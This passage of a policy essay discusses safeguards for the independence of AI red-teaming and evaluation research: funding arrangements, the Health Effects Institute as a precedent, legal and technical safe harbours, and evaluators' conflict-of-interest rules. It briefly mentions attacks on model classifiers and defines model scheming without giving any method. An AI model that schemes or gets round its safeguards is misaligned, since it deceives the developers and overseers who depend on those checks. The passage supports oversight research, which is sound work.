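| Limits on later hiring | Hope of a job with the sponsor | Friendships and past jobs | None of the arrangements above |
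| Access that criticism can't end | Fear of being shut out | Pressure through money | The EU's code of practice, in part |

Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and probably the weakest. It would have let mathematicians decline to work on FrontierMath, but it wouldn't have changed who owned the problems. Pooling money from several developers also protects researchers less than it appears to. If four developers each supply a quarter of a fund, none of them can do it much damage by leaving, but all four would dislike a proof that nobody can secure an agent that reads web pages.

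Outside selection has better evidence behind it, from a comparison of executives' and scientists' choices at the tobacco industry's research centre. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project leaves the choice of projects to UK AISI. But outside selection doesn't help if the chosen researchers can't publish or lose access halfway through, so research on a weakness that a developer can't patch would also need protection for publication and access.

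Limits on hiring are the hardest to recommend. They would remove an obvious temptation, but developers' fellowships are partly for recruiting, and Barnes says METR already has to compete with developers for staff. A year's wait before evaluators could join a company they had evaluated might be a reasonable compromise for senior people, but it could make the whole career unattractive to a fellow on a four-month stipend.

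### The Health Effects Institute

Air-pollution researchers have used most of these safeguards together for decades. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) began work in Boston in 1980. For most of its history, it has received about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the other half from vehicle and engine makers. The agency and the manufacturers each had reason to distrust research funded only by the other.

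HEI consults both sponsors when it plans its research, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the projects and oversees the work. A second committee, which had no part in selecting the study, reviews the results and publishes its comments alongside the researchers' report. HEI publishes negative results too, and it doesn't recommend policies.

HEI's best-known test came from a Harvard study of six American cities. In 1993 the researchers reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. When the EPA proposed stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the underlying data, which included confidential information about the participants. Harvard instead gave access to a team that HEI chose. In 2000 the team reported a figure of 28%, almost the same as the original. It also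 found that the link was stronger among less educated people.

HEI has also corrected its own research. In 2002, scientists on a large study it had funded found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of pollution's short-term effect on deaths. HEI arranged and published new analyses, which lowered the study's main estimate by about a third.

Some Republicans and industry allies still argued that a check by one selected team was no substitute for releasing the data, and in 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for it. They had a point about openness, though publication might have exposed participants' medical histories. A sceptic could also object that the two sponsors still influence which subjects HEI studies, and that a government or an industry can stop paying.

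A similar institute for AI could keep exploits confidential, since publishing them in full can be dangerous, while a team with no stake in the outcome checked a developer's claims about them. The second committee would be especially useful for research into how attacks work, because somebody has to judge whether the explanations are sound.

Three differences make HEI's approach harder to copy in AI. HEI's researchers can buy a car and measure its exhaust, whereas an AI institute would need developers' permission to examine unreleased models and safeguards. HEI can also work slowly. Its check of the six-city study took about three years, and a developer would have replaced the AI model being studied several times by then. Joint funding also protects a study best when the sponsors want different answers, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may be a weaker counterweight to developers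 than the EPA was to carmakers.

### Protection for people who don't ask permission

Researchers who want no money or favours from a developer can attack its public products on their own, but doing so may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. They also argue that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for independent access, because the programmes include too few kinds of people, are underfunded and aren't free of corporate incentives.

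Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post that accompanied their paper, they asked companies to adopt both.

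For research on attack mechanisms, the technical promise not to ban accounts may be more valuable than the legal promise not to sue. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans to develop its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, and most outside researchers have no such exemption. *Escaping Alignment* used only open-weight models, partly because commercial terms prohibited its experiments. A promise not to sue would have helped the researchers, but they would also have needed accounts that stayed open.

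Protection for researchers has improved unevenly since 2024. Companies that run bug bounties commonly promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but this is of limited use for jailbreaks, which the main public programmes exclude. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, but each client decides whether to adopt it.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. Of the safeguards on offer, the code comes closest to preventing developers from withdrawing access because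 of criticism, but it is voluntary, and the company assesses who qualifies as an evaluator.

American law offers researchers less protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that many of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from the copyright rule. That seems right, so Congress or the developers would have to solve the problem.

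Under a broad safe harbour, someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model, and the developer couldn't easily tell from the queries alone whether that was true. Registering researchers in advance would help, preferably with a university or another outside body so that the developer couldn't exclude people for having embarrassed it before.

### What refusing the money would cost

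Some evaluators think developers should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) compares the field with larger, established industries and says evaluators deserve a fair market price for their work. Apollo tests models for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no grants or investments from clients beyond the contract, and takes staff with a financial interest off the evaluation.

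These rules stop a client from buying a particular answer, but the client can still hire someone else next time. They also don't cover client money that arrives through a pooled fund. A few weeks after publishing them, Apollo appeared among the recipients of the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic had helped pay for and the Frontier Model Forum now ran. Apollo has tested models for both companies. It may reasonably regard a grant from a pooled fund as different from a gift by a client.

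The argument for taking developers' money is that without it there may be less research, done by less qualified people. Barnes says recruiting is METR's main constraint and that developers' soaring pay makes it harder. Governments could fill some of the gap, but Berger says their institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Developers' money has also supported research that embarrassed developers, including the repeated-sampling attack on Anthropic's own model.

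Suppose developers fund 30 studies and keep five secret, while a field without their money could manage only 12 but would publish them all. The funded field gives the public 25 studies, about twice as many. The public is better off with the funded field if the five secret studies covered ordinary exploits, but the smaller field might have served it better if one of them showed that a whole kind of safeguard can't work.

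METR has refused developers' money and still obtained some of the deepest access available to any outsider, which suggests that an organisation with other donors doesn't have to accept payment to get access. It does have to stay on good enough terms with developers to be given access again. Most small research groups couldn't raise as much from foundations as METR does, and a developer's grant may decide whether their work happens at all. They would be safer taking the grant through an outside body that chooses the projects and guarantees the right to publish. A group that can fund itself without developers would still gain more from dependable access than from another grant.
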